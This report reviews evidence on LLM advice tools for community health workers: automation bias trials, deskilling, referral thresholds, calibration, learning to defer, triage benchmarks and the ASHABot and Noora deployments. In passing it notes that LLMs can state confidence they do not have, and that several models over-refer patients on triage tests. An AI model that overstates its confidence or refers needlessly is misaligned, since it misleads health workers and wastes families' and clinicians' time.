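Medical expertise takes years to build, so a short course on AI's weaknesses would be an attractive substitute. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

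Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unaltered recommendations from GPT-4o and 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. All of them could also use conventional references, and looking at the AI's advice was optional. About 70% of each group looked at it, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

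Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes a scoring system that gives points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagnostic reasoning score** | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
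| **Accuracy of the top diagnosis** | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on those, the gap in reasoning scores on the other three would be about 28 points.

Twenty hours of training did not fully protect these physicians from bad advice, but it may still have helped. Every physician had taken the course, so we don't know whether untrained colleagues would have lost more than 14 points, fewer or the same number. The study also had no group working without AI. As in the mammography experiment, part of the gap may therefore come from the absence of correct advice rather than from physicians adopting the planted errors.

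Two other trials with doctors also cannot show what difference AI training made, because every participant had it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* had 60 participants, and *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial of confidence signals, had 72.

Lessons about AI probably have only a modest effect. Skitka's students knew that their computer aid could fail, and they still followed most of its wrong instructions. A general warning does not tell people which answer is wrong. People also defer to wrong advice from other humans. *Augmentation or erosion* cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and their accuracy suffered to a similar extent under both labels. A course that taught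 them only to distrust AI would not address the wider habit of deferring to advice.

The same review reports that knowledge gaps contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as cognitive biases do, and that training aimed only at biases has had inconsistent results. Practice on the relevant medical problems might therefore protect a CHW more than an equally long course about LLMs, but nobody has compared the two.

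### Can using AI wear skills away?

If expertise protects against wrong advice, a tool that gradually weakened its users' expertise would make them more vulnerable. Much of the concern about this comes from a study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark possible growths on the screen during the examination.

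*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

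Rogelberg (2025) reports in Fortune that Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, was surprised by the result and suspected that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible. The study didn't measure the cause. Doctors used to seeing marks on the screen may have searched less carefully without them, which would be a change in habit but not necessarily a loss of skill.

The main objection is that the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. Other changes between the two periods, such as in season, workload or the kind of patient, could have affected the detection rate. According to HMP Global Learning Network, a medical publisher, people in the study aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of an adenoma compared with younger people, and men had 1.8 times the odds of women. A shift towards younger patients or women could therefore look like a loss of skill. The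 researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found 31% lower odds of detection after the introduction of AI (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). Age and sex can't explain the fall, but other differences might.

Three months is also too short to show whether the decline would continue or disappear. Evidence from other centres may conflict with the finding of a decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's findings "a reassuring signal".

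Even if the Polish decline is real, the software still helps doctors while it is running. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a trial of 685 patients in which doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients when they used AI and 40.4% when they did not. A hospital where the software always works might accept some loss of unaided skill in exchange for that benefit. The trade-off is worse for a CHW who regularly has to work without the tool because her phone runs out of power or the homes she visits have no signal.

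A CHW could also learn from a tool, as Penda's officers seem to have done. Their alerts came after they had written their own notes, so they got feedback on decisions they had already made. A chatbot that answers before a CHW has thought about the case gives her less practice. The timing of the advice may affect whether she gains or loses skill, but neither the Penda study nor the Polish one tested this.

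### What carries over to community health workers

The experiments with doctors support a cautious prediction that CHWs will catch fewer medical errors than specialists would, but not an estimate of how many fewer. Even the inexperienced readers in the mammography study were radiologists, and their task was to interpret an image. An ASHA judging advice about breastfeeding has a different task, and she may have more experience with it than a radiologist does.

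Years of service do little to make up for a lack of knowledge about the particular question. The ASHAs in Rajasthan had almost 15 years of experience on average, but said they would follow about 60% of the wrong answers.

Moosa Munnee and colleagues found that the community health extension workers in Lagos reported disagreeing with ChatGPT less than the doctors did, even though the extension workers had practised for longer (a median of four years compared with two). But 11 of the 12 doctors had used an LLM before, compared with five of the 12 extension workers. Familiarity with LLMs, medical education or both could explain why the doctors reported more disagreement.

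A health worker who works alone has no colleague to catch her mistakes. In Swedish breast screening, by contrast, two people normally read each mammogram. The participants in these experiments decided individually, so the results don't show how much a colleague would have helped. On a home visit, the chance that a CHW accepts a wrong answer may be close to the chance that it reaches the patient.

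*Augmentation or erosion* proposes testing clinicians regularly without AI to see whether their unaided performance changes. A CHW supervisor could do something similar at a monthly meeting by asking workers to answer a few cases without their phones. The review presents regular testing as an idea for research, and nobody yet knows how often to test or how large a decline should cause concern.

### AI courses for community health workers

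AI training for CHWs is already available. CHW Central's *Artificial Intelligence Literacy for Community Health Workers!* (2026) lists a free two-hour course from Johnson & Johnson and the training company TechChange. The course introduces AI, privacy and the limits of AI tools, and aims to teach workers to evaluate answers before acting on them. CHW Central's *AI for Community Health Workers* (2026) describes a course that teaches workers to remove details that identify the client, look for bias, and verify facts and links. Both listings say that no evaluation data are available.

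The advice to verify facts is sensible, but the worker needs something to check them against. In a home without a signal, she may have only a printed guide or her memory. A useful course would have her practise checking facts with the materials she carries. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* recommends that developers design tools with CHWs from the start, instead of building a tool and then training people to use it. It acknowledges that this approach still needs testing for AI literacy.

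Sehgal and colleagues studied, with ASHAs, a chatbot for practising difficult conversations. It does not teach workers to judge AI advice, but the researchers note that ASHAs' tendency to defer to AI matters for how designers present even a training chatbot. A worker who mistakes the simulated conversation for medical instruction could learn something false from it.

Large training trials with ASHAs are feasible. *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of digital approaches for training frontline health workers* (2026) randomly assigned 339 ASHAs in rural Madhya Pradesh, India, to learn about depression care through a self-guided digital course, the same course with remote coaching, or classroom teaching. Between 87% and 96% completed their training. Knowledge scores rose in all three groups, with similar gains in the coached digital and classroom groups.

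To test whether AI training protects against wrong advice, researchers would need to show trained and untrained community health workers a mix of correct and wrong advice and count how often they followed each. A knowledge test would not be enough, because a worker can learn that chatbots make mistakes and still accept the next mistake. The trial would need to include correct advice because a course that made workers suspicious of everything could lead them to reject good advice as well as bad.

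Such a trial would not need to be very large. If untrained CHWs followed 60% of wrong answers and training cut this to 40%, about 95 workers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if each worker judged only one wrong answer. Repeating the test a few months later would show whether the effect lasted once workers had grown used to a tool that was usually right.

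## When should an AI tool refer a case instead of answering?

Even experienced, trained health workers miss many wrong answers from AI tools, so a safe tool should sometimes hand the question over to a clinician instead of answering. Handing over too rarely exposes patients to wrong advice, while handing over too often sends families on needless journeys and takes up clinicians' time. *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care*, a 2026 commentary whose authors include two Gates Foundation employees, argues that the thresholds for escalating a case need to be explicit and tested.

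### A rule for handing over

The choice depends on five quantities:

- **p** is the chance that the tool's advice is wrong.
- **c** is the chance that the worker catches the error.
- **H** is the harm of acting on wrong advice.
- **R** is the cost of handing over, including travel, delay and the families who never reach the clinic.
- **q** is the chance that the clinician gets it wrong.

If the tool answers, the patient comes to harm only when the advice is wrong and the worker misses the error. The expected harm is p(1 − c)H. If the tool hands over, the cost R arises whatever the clinician says, and the clinician's possible mistake adds qH. In this simplified model, the tool should answer only if:

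p(1 − c)H < R + qH

Suppose acting on wrong advice does 100 units of harm, referring a case to a clinician does 4, and clinicians make an equally harmful error in 1% of cases. Referral then does 4 + (0.01 × 100) = 5 units of harm on average, so the tool should answer only if the chance that the health worker will act on wrong advice is below 5%.

| Errors the worker catches | The tool may answer if its chance of error is below |
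|---|---|
| **90%** | 50% |
| **50%** | 10% |
| **None** | 5% |

A tool that is wrong 8% of the time could answer a worker who catches half of its mistakes, but it should refer the case if she catches none. Because automation bias makes workers miss more mistakes, the tool should refer cases more readily, even when its accuracy stays the same.

The ASHAs in Rajasthan rejected about 40% of the wrong answers, which would put the limit at 8.3%. They rejected only 6% when the answer was worded as a colleague's story and 92% when it was worded as a message from the health department. At those rates, changing the wording alone would move the limit from 5.3% to 62.5%. These rates are too uncertain to use for setting a real limit.

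The model assumes that a caught error causes no harm. If a worker catches half of the errors but then finds the right answer only 60% of the time, as in the earlier worked example, she avoids harm from only 30% of the errors, and the limit falls from 10% to about 7%. The model also leaves out correct advice that workers reject. A single value of c can mislead too, because workers probably catch absurd answers more often than plausible ones.

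### What does handing over cost?

The 1% error rate for clinicians is optimistic. In *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, the protocol for a study in Rwanda, Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025) estimate that general practitioners make correct referral decisions in 73.3% of cases. If clinicians erred in the other 26.7%, handing over would mean a loss of 30.7 units, and the tool could answer with an error rate of up to 31% even if workers caught none of its errors.

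But 73.3% is probably an average grade converted to a percentage, not the share of decisions that were correct. Menon and colleagues took it from the benchmark by Rutunda and colleagues, along with "accuracy" figures of 92.0% for Gemini-2 and 79.7% for Meditron. Those two figures nearly match the models' average grades out of 5 when the grades are converted to percentages.

Clinicians sometimes disagree about who needs urgent care. Noora Health, a non-profit, answers medical questions from Indian families on WhatsApp. Two of its clinicians separately labelled 769 messages as emergencies or not, and they disagreed on 17% of them (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026, *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India*).

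The cost R varies even more, because many families never complete the journey. *Community Health Workers and Stand-Alone or Integrated Case Management of Malaria*, a systematic review, found that a median of 67.1% of referred patients reached a health facility in the six studies that reported it. *Estimating the cost of referral and willingness to pay for referral* describes a Ugandan programme in which fewer than half of referred children did. But *Assessment of the uptake of neonatal and young infant referrals* found that 104 of 110 mothers interviewed in an informal settlement in urban South Africa had taken their babies to a facility.

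Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of 100 units of harm without clinic care, and the journey itself counts as 0.7 units. If a third of families never go, their missed care adds 3.3 units and R is 4, as in the example. The rule's limit is then 10% for a worker who catches half of the errors. It drops to 4.4% if only 5% of families never go, and rises to 14.4% if 55% never go.

So under this rule, a tool answers more often where clinics are hardest to reach. That is reasonable if the only alternative is a referral the family will ignore, but a programme may do better by making it easier to hand over a case, for example with a phone call to a nurse. Families are also more likely to complete a referral when the illness looks serious. In a Sierra Leone programme described in the review, about 90% of patients with severe malaria completed their referral, compared with 1% of those whose malaria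 test was negative.

### Cases that need a clinician whatever the model's confidence

An AI tool should refer some cases to a clinician however small the estimated chance of error. The clearest cases are children with danger signs. In integrated community case management, an approach backed by WHO and UNICEF, CHWs treat malaria, pneumonia and diarrhoea in children under five, but they must refer any child with a danger sign. These signs include convulsions, inability to drink, unusual sleepiness and chest indrawing, in which the lower chest pulls in as the child breathes in.

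A fixed rule is safer here because the possible harm is large and there is little evidence about the tool's accuracy. If a mistake does 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, the limit on the tool's error rate falls from 10% to 2.8% for a worker who catches half of the errors. To be reasonably sure that a tool's error rate is below 2.8%, a programme would have to test it on about 107 such children and find no mistakes. In the Tanzanian survey, one sick child in 300 was extremely lethargic or unconscious. At that rate, a programme would have to examine about 32,000 sick children to find 107.

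CHWs without AI miss some of these referrals. *Management of children with danger signs in integrated community case management care* reviewed records from rural Uganda and found that CHWs referred 78% of 229 children with a recorded danger sign. This figure excludes children whose danger signs the CHW did not notice.

A tool can apply a referral rule based on danger signs only if the worker checks for them. *Testing a simplified tool and training package* reports that in the Democratic Republic of Congo, CHWs with the simplified tool and training checked for all the relevant danger signs in 63% of children, compared with 26% in the comparison group. They also correctly referred 20 of 23 children with danger signs, while the comparison group correctly referred half.

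When a danger sign is present, the tool should immediately show a fixed instruction to refer the child, without waiting for a clinician to read the worker's message. *MATRI* (2026) describes an Indian maternal-health assistant that works similarly. Before the LLM writes anything, a separate layer checks the message for high-risk symptoms and, if it finds any, sends a reply that experts wrote in advance. The reply should probably also remind the worker to tell the family to go to the clinic even if the child seems better. In the Ugandan study of referral costs, children who received a first treatment from the CHW were less likely to reach the clinic, possibly because they seemed to improve.

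An answer can be medically correct and still recommend a task that the person who asked isn't permitted to do. ASHAs provide basic medicines such as oral contraceptives and refer critical patients, according to *Refresher Training through Digital and Physical, Card-Based Game* (2026). *Analysis of AWW (Anganwadi Workers) Training Content, ILA (Incremental Learning Approach) Modules* (2026) sets out the steps to take in India when a newborn has a danger sign. An ASHA gives the first dose of antibiotic by mouth, an ANM gives the first injection, and the baby then goes to hospital. If neither can come within an hour or two, the family should leave for the hospital at once.

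A chatbot that gave an ASHA the right dose for the injection would score well on a medical test but still encourage her to act outside her role. Estimates of p that count only medical errors would leave out this kind of failure. The tool therefore needs information about the user's role, and it should refer questions about tasks she isn't permitted to do to someone who can act on them.

**Missing findings.** A symptom can be harmless or urgent depending on a fact the worker has left out. Jagga and colleagues give the example of fever, which is an emergency in a newborn but usually not in an older child. The tool should first ask for the missing fact, then refer the case if the worker can't obtain it, for example because she has no thermometer or no way to measure oxygen. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of LLMs that advise patients, found that differences in performance depended less on model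 family than on whether the model detected missing information.

Fixed referral rules don't necessarily increase referrals. In *Implementation and evaluation of a community health workers-led digital integrated diseases screening*, Ngabonziza, Suleiman and colleagues (2026) studied a rule-based phone tool in five Rwandan districts. For pregnant women, the tool starts with questions about danger signs, and any positive answer leads to an emergency referral before the rest of the screening. Community health workers using the tool referred 44.9% of patients, compared with 59.2% in the same months of the previous year, when they used paper.

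The fall may not all be good news. The researchers compared 3,060 patients with more than 33,000 a year earlier, and the two groups may have had different illnesses. They found no evidence of harm to patients who stayed in the community, but they set out to measure referrals and completed referrals, not health. People with tuberculosis symptoms were supposed to go to a health facility for testing, yet the paper counts 318 of the 431 people flagged for tuberculosis as managed in the community. This could reflect how the system recorded cases, or some people may have missed a test they needed.

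### Estimating the chance that an answer is wrong

For all other cases, the tool needs an estimate of p for the particular question. Agweyu and colleagues found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of AI Consult responses, but an average like this is only a starting point, because some questions are much harder than others.

Developers can estimate how likely an LLM's answer is to be correct by asking the LLM to state how confident it is. They can also use the probabilities the LLM calculates as it chooses each word, which works best when the answer is short, such as "refer" or "treat at home". Other options are to put the same question to the LLM several times and see how often the answers agree, or to train a second model on past answers that clinicians have graded.

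An LLM's stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect and probably the least trustworthy. It generates "I am 95% sure" in the same way as the rest of its answer, by predicting likely text, so the number may not match how often the LLM is right. Training that rewards answers people like may also favour confident-sounding ones.

Suppose an LLM states 95% confidence in each of 1,000 answers, but only 850 are correct. A tool that used the stated confidence would set p at 5%. The limit on p is 10% for workers who catch half of the tool's errors, so it would answer all 1,000 of their questions. But the real p is 15%, so answering would cause an average of 7.5 units of harm per question, compared with 5 for handing over.

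Agreement between repeated answers has a different weakness, which is that a model can make the same mistake every time. When Jagga and colleagues ran their triage system three times on the same messages, the share of emergencies it found stayed between 86.1% and 87.0%, so it missed more than one in eight on each run.

Whatever method they use, developers have to check the estimates against graded answers. A score of 90% is well calibrated if clinicians find that 90% of the answers with that score are correct. Developers should use questions from CHWs in their own language and check each condition separately, because a score that is accurate on average could still be too high for questions about newborns and too low for questions about family planning.

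### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold is based only on the tool's chance of error. The decision to refer should also depend on the clinician's chance of error, because there is little point in referring a question that the clinician is even more likely to get wrong. "Learning to defer" methods train a model to take both into account.

The developers start with past cases for which they have the correct answer, the model's answer and a clinician's answer. Assuming the worker catches no errors, each wrong answer from the model adds H to a running total. Each hand-over adds R, plus H if the clinician was wrong. Training adjusts the model to minimise this total. The model learns to recognise the kinds of case in which handing over gives a lower total, and applies this to new patients for whom nobody yet knows the right answer.

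Two invented cases illustrate the difference from a confidence threshold, with H = 100 and R = 4:

| | Model's chance of error | Clinician's chance of error | Harm if the tool answers | Harm if it hands over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1** | 20% | 5% | 20 | 9 |
| **Case 2** | 40% | 45% | 40 | 49 |

A tool that handed over whenever its own chance of error exceeded 30% would answer case 1 and hand over case 2, which is the more harmful choice both times. A tool trained by learning to defer should do the reverse. Still, a 40% chance of error is alarming whoever answers, and a patient like the one in case 2 may need a test that neither the tool nor the clinician has asked for.

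The main obstacle is getting enough labelled cases. *L2D-Clinical* (2026) applied the method to medical text and lists this need as a limitation. The study did not have to collect clinicians' answers because its smaller model deferred to GPT-5 rather than to a person. Such answers can be scarce. Noora receives more than 50,000 medical questions a month, but its clinicians had time to label only 769 for its dataset.

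A clinician's performance and workload can also change. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) deals with experts whose performance shifts, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) deals with experts who have too many cases waiting. A model trained on the work of a rested nurse with a short queue could refer too many cases to the same nurse at the end of a busy day.

The usual form of learning to defer treats the model's answer as the final decision, but a community health worker may reject it. To account for this, developers would need records of which wrong answers workers caught and which they followed, and almost nobody has collected these.

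### How well do LLMs judge who needs a clinic?

Tests of LLM triage (sorting patients by how urgently they need care) often reward caution so heavily that a useless tool would pass. *IyàwóBench* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) gave six LLMs 200 invented fever cases based on statistics from Nigerian health centres. The models had to choose between immediate referral, same-day referral and treatment at the health centre. All six scored 100% for safety because none recommended treatment at the centre for any of the 100 emergencies.

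A program that sent every patient to hospital would also have scored 100% for safety. So would one that wrote nonsense, because the safety score counted unreadable answers as safe. Two of the models got almost no cases right because their answers did not contain any of the three required labels in a form the software could read, but these answers were still counted as safe. The best model chose the correct level for 67.5% of patients.

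A second version of the test, by Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026), in *IyawoBench v2.0*, counted errors in both directions. The number of correct decisions for each level of urgency can be worked out from its percentages:

| Model | Treat at the health centre | Refer the same day | Refer immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 21 of 40 | 5 of 60 | 100 of 100 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 31 of 40 | 5 of 60 | 100 of 100 |
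| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 38 of 40 | 31 of 60 | 23 of 100 |

Claude and Llama 3.1 8B were both perfectly safe by the first version's measure. Claude caught every emergency but referred nearly half of the patients who could have stayed. If 800 of every 1,000 patients could safely stay, that rate would mean 380 unnecessary referrals. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model of the kind that might run on a phone without a signal, rarely referred patients unnecessarily, but it told 77 of the 100 emergency patients to go later the same day.

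These figures should be treated with caution. Gabriel and Olawuyi work for Iyawo Health, which runs an AI triage platform in Nigeria, and in the first version a single author set the correct answers. Small changes in the set-up may also affect the results greatly, since Llama 3.3 70B got 43% of the 200 cases right in the first version and 68% of the same cases right in the second. The paper's rankings by weighted error score are also unreliable. It reports a slightly lower score for Llama 3.3 than for Claude in its "balanced" scenario, but its own weights and error counts give Claude the lower score. No health worker took part in either test.

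Other tests also show over-referral. *ALLMTS* (2026) re-ran two earlier triage methods with GPT-5.2 on 50 scenarios. The methods overestimated urgency in 20% and 24% of cases, and underestimated it in 10% and 18%. The researchers' own system, which followed external rules, made one mistake in 50, although an independent test would be more convincing. *CARE-Bench* found that over-referral remained high for respiratory and infectious diseases, which make up much of a CHW's work.

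But LLMs can also refer too few patients. In *Dental-TriageBench* (2026), models missed more of the necessary dental referrals than dentists did, especially when a patient had several problems. A programme therefore can't assume that a tool will err on the side of caution.

The format of a test can distort its results. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) examines how much making models pick from a list contributes to their apparent failures. A real tool may also have to produce a fixed label for software to act on. If the software can't read that label, the tool has failed even if its explanation is good.

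Choosing the right referral seems harder for AI tools than recognising that a patient needs one. *CPGPrompt* (2026) turned three clinical guidelines into steps for an LLM, which then missed none of the patients who needed a referral. Its F1 scores for choosing the right kind of referral, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms, ranged from 0.44 to 0.77 out of 1. In *Please Reach Out* (2026), eight LLMs recommended professional help more often as users described more severe mental health symptoms, but half seldom mentioned a helpline at any level of severity.

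### A live triage system in India

Noora's system has had more real use than any of these. Its users are families and nurses, not CHWs, but their messages resemble those a CHW might send. They are short, mix languages and often leave out the patient's age or stage of pregnancy.

At first, an LLM used a list of danger signs to decide whether each message was an emergency. On 427 test messages, it found 83 of the 147 emergencies (56.5%). Clinicians then wrote 231 rules, for example that burning urination in pregnancy is an emergency only if the woman also has a fever. With the rules in its instructions, the same LLM found 123 (83.7%).

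In the version that Noora adopted, the LLM only translates the message and picks out the symptoms and the patient's circumstances. Ordinary software then applies the rules. This version found 119 emergencies (81.0%), but the difference from the previous version could easily be due to chance. Its design lets clinicians see whether a mistake came from the translation, the symptoms or the rules. They can also add rules without changing the LLM's instructions, and have added 48.

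Better detection also brought more false alarms. The reported scores imply about 73 on the test messages, compared with 44 for the original system. Noora caught 36 more emergencies, though it still missed 28, and raised about 29 more false alarms. Under the rule for handing over, that change is worthwhile unless a false alarm is more than about 1.2 times as bad as a missed emergency.

Since its launch, the system has sorted 152,421 messages and flagged 18.7% as emergencies. Jagga and colleagues report an over-escalation rate of 17.8% and no increase in missed emergencies. Both findings depend on nurses correcting the system's labels while they work, and the researchers acknowledge that nurses under time pressure make mistakes. Automation bias could make the system look better than it is, because a nurse who accepts a wrong "not an emergency" label misses the emergency and the records show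 no error.

### The Rwandan study of referral decisions

The "silent" trial that PATH and its partners began in Rwanda in July 2025 should provide the most relevant estimate of p. PATH says the country's existing protocols, which use preset questions, lead CHWs to refer some patients too late and others unnecessarily. Menon and colleagues planned to test whether an LLM would do better on the same patients.

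Under the plan, 100 CHWs in two districts would record 800 consultations on their phones. Half the CHWs would use paper guidelines and half an app with the national protocol. Software would transcribe each conversation and translate it from Kinyarwanda into English. GPT-4 would then decide whether to refer the patient, without seeing the CHW's decision, and panels of three general practitioners would judge both decisions from the transcript. In a second analysis, the panels would also consider how the patient was doing after five or 14 days.

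The study counts unnecessary and missed referrals separately, so its results could show whether GPT-4 over-refers as much as the models did on the Nigerian cases. But it excludes medical emergencies, where a missed referral would do the most harm. It also excludes anyone unwilling to go to a health centre if referred, so it will provide little evidence about families who don't go when referred.

The judges, too, see only the transcript. If the CHW never asked about convulsions, neither GPT-4 nor the doctors can know whether the child had any, and they may agree on a wrong decision. The follow-up visits could reveal some of these mistakes.

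The results do not appear to have been published by early December 2026. PATH first expected them in September 2025, and the protocol later gave December 2025. PATH's project page, *Large language models for health equity*, lists the protocol and launch announcement for the Rwandan study but no findings. Until the results appear, the comparison has to rest on older studies of CHWs working without AI. The systematic review of malaria programmes found three that reported the share of severe cases CHWs correctly referred, which ranged from 29.4% to 70.0%. A tool could do better than these CHWs and still miss a worrying number of emergencies.

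## How do tools pass questions to nurses and doctors?

Passing a question to a clinician helps a patient only if the clinician replies in time, which is hard to arrange. In the field study of ASHABot, the WhatsApp assistant for ASHAs, the chatbot passed 264 questions to nurses, and the ASHAs got an agreed answer to 19 of them.

### One question's route through ASHABot

Khushi Baby and Microsoft Research built ASHABot using GPT-4 and a knowledge base that doctors curated from government guidelines and ASHA training manuals. On WhatsApp, the bot is called ASHA Saheli, which means a female friend of ASHAs. The name fits the preference for a peer's voice that Wadhwa and colleagues found.

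Suppose an ASHA records a message in Hindi asking how to take Mala-N, a contraceptive pill. The software transcribes the message, translates it into English and searches the knowledge base. If it finds relevant passages, GPT-4 uses them to write an answer, which goes to her without a nurse or doctor seeing it first.

If the search finds nothing, the ASHA receives an "I don't know" message with a transcript of her question, so she can check whether the software transcribed it correctly. ASHABot then asks several ANMs whether they are willing to answer. Those who agree receive the question with the original recording and can reply by text or voice.

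An LLM combines the replies, following instructions that the researchers published in *ASHABot*:

1. Count the replies that contain relevant information. If there are fewer than three, send the question to more ANMs.
2. Look for contradictions. If there are none, merge the replies into one short answer.
3. If ANMs contradict each other, use the most common version. If there is a tie on any point, send no answer and ask more ANMs.
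4. Leave the minority view and the disagreement out of the final answer.

These instructions use the Mala-N question as a worked example, with seven replies, one of which is just "yes". The merged answer tells the ASHA what to do about a missed pill, although only one ANM had mentioned this. A "consensus" answer can therefore include a detail from a single ANM, as long as at least three gave relevant replies and nobody contradicted that detail. If the ANM who mentioned missed pills had been wrong, the ASHA would have received her mistake as the group's answer.

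Another example shows the opposite problem. Five ANMs are asked how much an ASHA earns for supporting a sterilisation and when the money arrives. Four say 600 rupees, but they split evenly on whether it takes one month or two, so the ASHA gets no answer, not even the amount they agreed on.

Voting works best when people make independent mistakes. If each ANM is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of three will be right 89.6% of the time. The benefit disappears if all three learned the same outdated rule. In the field study, two ANMs who were neighbours discussed questions and answered on each other's phones, so their votes were not independent.

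Doctors on the research team then decide whether to add the ANMs' answer to the knowledge base. If they do, ASHABot can answer the next ASHA who asks without involving a nurse.

### What happened in the field

Twenty ASHAs and 15 ANMs in Salumbar, Rajasthan, used ASHABot in their real work for 107 days in 2024.

| | Number |
|---|---|
| **Messages from ASHAs** | 1,761 |
| **Clinical questions** | 1,612 |
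| **Answered automatically** | 1,348 (83.6% of clinical questions) |
| **Handed over to ANMs** | 264 (16.4% of clinical questions) |
| **Consensus answers** | 19 (7.2% of those handed over) |

One ASHA sent ASHABot 555 messages and two sent none. More than half of the messages were taps on follow-up questions that ASHABot had suggested.

ASHABot sent the ANMs 6,915 invitations to answer, and they accepted 22%. An individual ANM took an average of 31 hours to reply, and a consensus answer took 59 hours to reach the ASHA. By then she had usually found an answer elsewhere. The two groups were also active at different times. ASHAs sent 37% of their messages between 5 and 9 a.m., and no ANM replied after 5 p.m.

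The researchers don't report how often ANMs disagreed. Questions needed at least three replies but received an average of 2.28, so the main problem was probably too few replies. Since that average is close to three, some questions probably had enough replies but still failed because of a tie or an irrelevant reply.

ANMs gave several reasons for ignoring questions. They received no payment or other reward for answering. Some found the questions too basic, while others feared leaving a record of what they didn't know. Some questions also couldn't be answered as written, such as one about a dose that left out whether the patient was a mother or a newborn, and ANMs had no way to ask for the missing information.

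### Signs of over-reliance

ASHAs first tested ASHABot on questions they could already answer. When it did well, they gradually stopped checking its answers, although they had been warned in training that it could be wrong.

In a pilot, Khushi Baby's staff judged nine of 299 answers (3%) inaccurate. Three of the errors came from inconsistencies in the government documents. The researchers don't report an error rate for the 1,348 automatic answers in the field study. At the pilot's rate, about 40 would have been wrong, though the number may have been lower because the researchers had corrected some of the problems by then. Even so, only one of the 18 ASHAs they interviewed recalled any answers that conflicted with what she knew. She mentioned two, and the researchers judged ASHABot right both times.

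One of the two was about when to take iron tablets. The ASHA asked her ANM, who wrongly agreed with her, so asking a supervisor led her to reject correct advice.

ASHABot hands over a question only when it can't find an answer, so this doesn't catch wrong automatic answers. It doesn't weigh how likely an error is and how much harm it could do, which the rule in the previous section would require.

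Another ASHA had mixed up two babies' vaccines during a crowded session. ASHABot told her she could give the missed vaccines the following month, and she relaxed. She said she would otherwise have kept returning to both homes to check on the babies. The advice may have been correct, but it replaced visits that could have revealed a problem.

ASHAs said they would be more inclined to believe ASHABot than an auxiliary nurse midwife (ANM) if the two disagreed. ASHABot's welcome messages mentioned the state health ministry, and some ASHAs had seen ANMs make mistakes. This preference suggests over-reliance, but the study didn't measure it, since the researchers didn't plant any wrong answers to see whether ASHAs would accept them. The researchers also interviewed only the more active users.

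### Wider use, few new results

ASHABot has since reached many more workers. Microsoft's *How ASHABot empowers rural India's frontline health workers* reports 869 ASHAs and more than 24,000 messages. Ho and Jain, in *Lessons from deploying HealthBots with experts-in-the-loop*, later report more than 11,000 ASHAs and 50,000 answered questions in five districts of Rajasthan and Maharashtra. That is about five questions per ASHA, compared with 88 messages each in the field study, where a field worker regularly phoned participants to encourage them.

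Microsoft says the nurses' combined answers come back "within hours", but in the field study they took almost two and a half days on average. The process may have become faster, but neither account gives waiting times, the share of questions handed over or the number of wrong answers. Khushi Baby's *Resources* page lists a 2026 study, labelled as an internal analysis, of an LLM assistant deployed among community health workers for twelve months. Its results do not appear to be public.

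Khushi Baby promises "a human on every escalation" for the AI tools it is now testing. ASHABot had 15 people to handle the questions it escalated, but most of those questions still went unanswered.

### A clinician before every answer

In another arrangement, a clinician sees every question before any advice goes out, as at HEP Assist, the Ethiopian call centre. The supervisor who takes a CHW's call can ask about a missing symptom and ignore a bad suggestion from the AI, but a supervisor has to be free to answer the phone.

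Noora Health, which answers Indian families' medical questions, does this on a larger scale. It says a team of nurses and doctors replies to patients and caregivers with help from an AI assistant built for the staff. According to Stanford's *Strengthening Maternal and Infant Care through GenAI Mobile Messaging*, 20 people handle about 10,000 messages a day from India, Bangladesh and Indonesia, in eight languages.

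That is 500 messages per person per day, or less than a minute each in an eight-hour shift. Many messages need little thought, however. If the same 20 people answered only the roughly 50,000 medical questions that Noora receives each month, each person would have about 83 a day and nearly six minutes per question.

Like HEP Assist's partners, Noora plans to reduce the clinician's role. It wants to automate routine exchanges so that staff can concentrate on complex cases.

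### Checking a sample afterwards

PROMPTS, a text-message service in Kenya, serves pregnant women and new mothers rather than CHWs. NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026) reports that the service receives 15,000 questions a day. AI answers most of them, but the system flags about 7% of messages as potentially urgent and sends them directly to a nurse, who can read the woman's earlier questions and phone her. The 18 nurses who do this work around the clock also audit the AI's answers.

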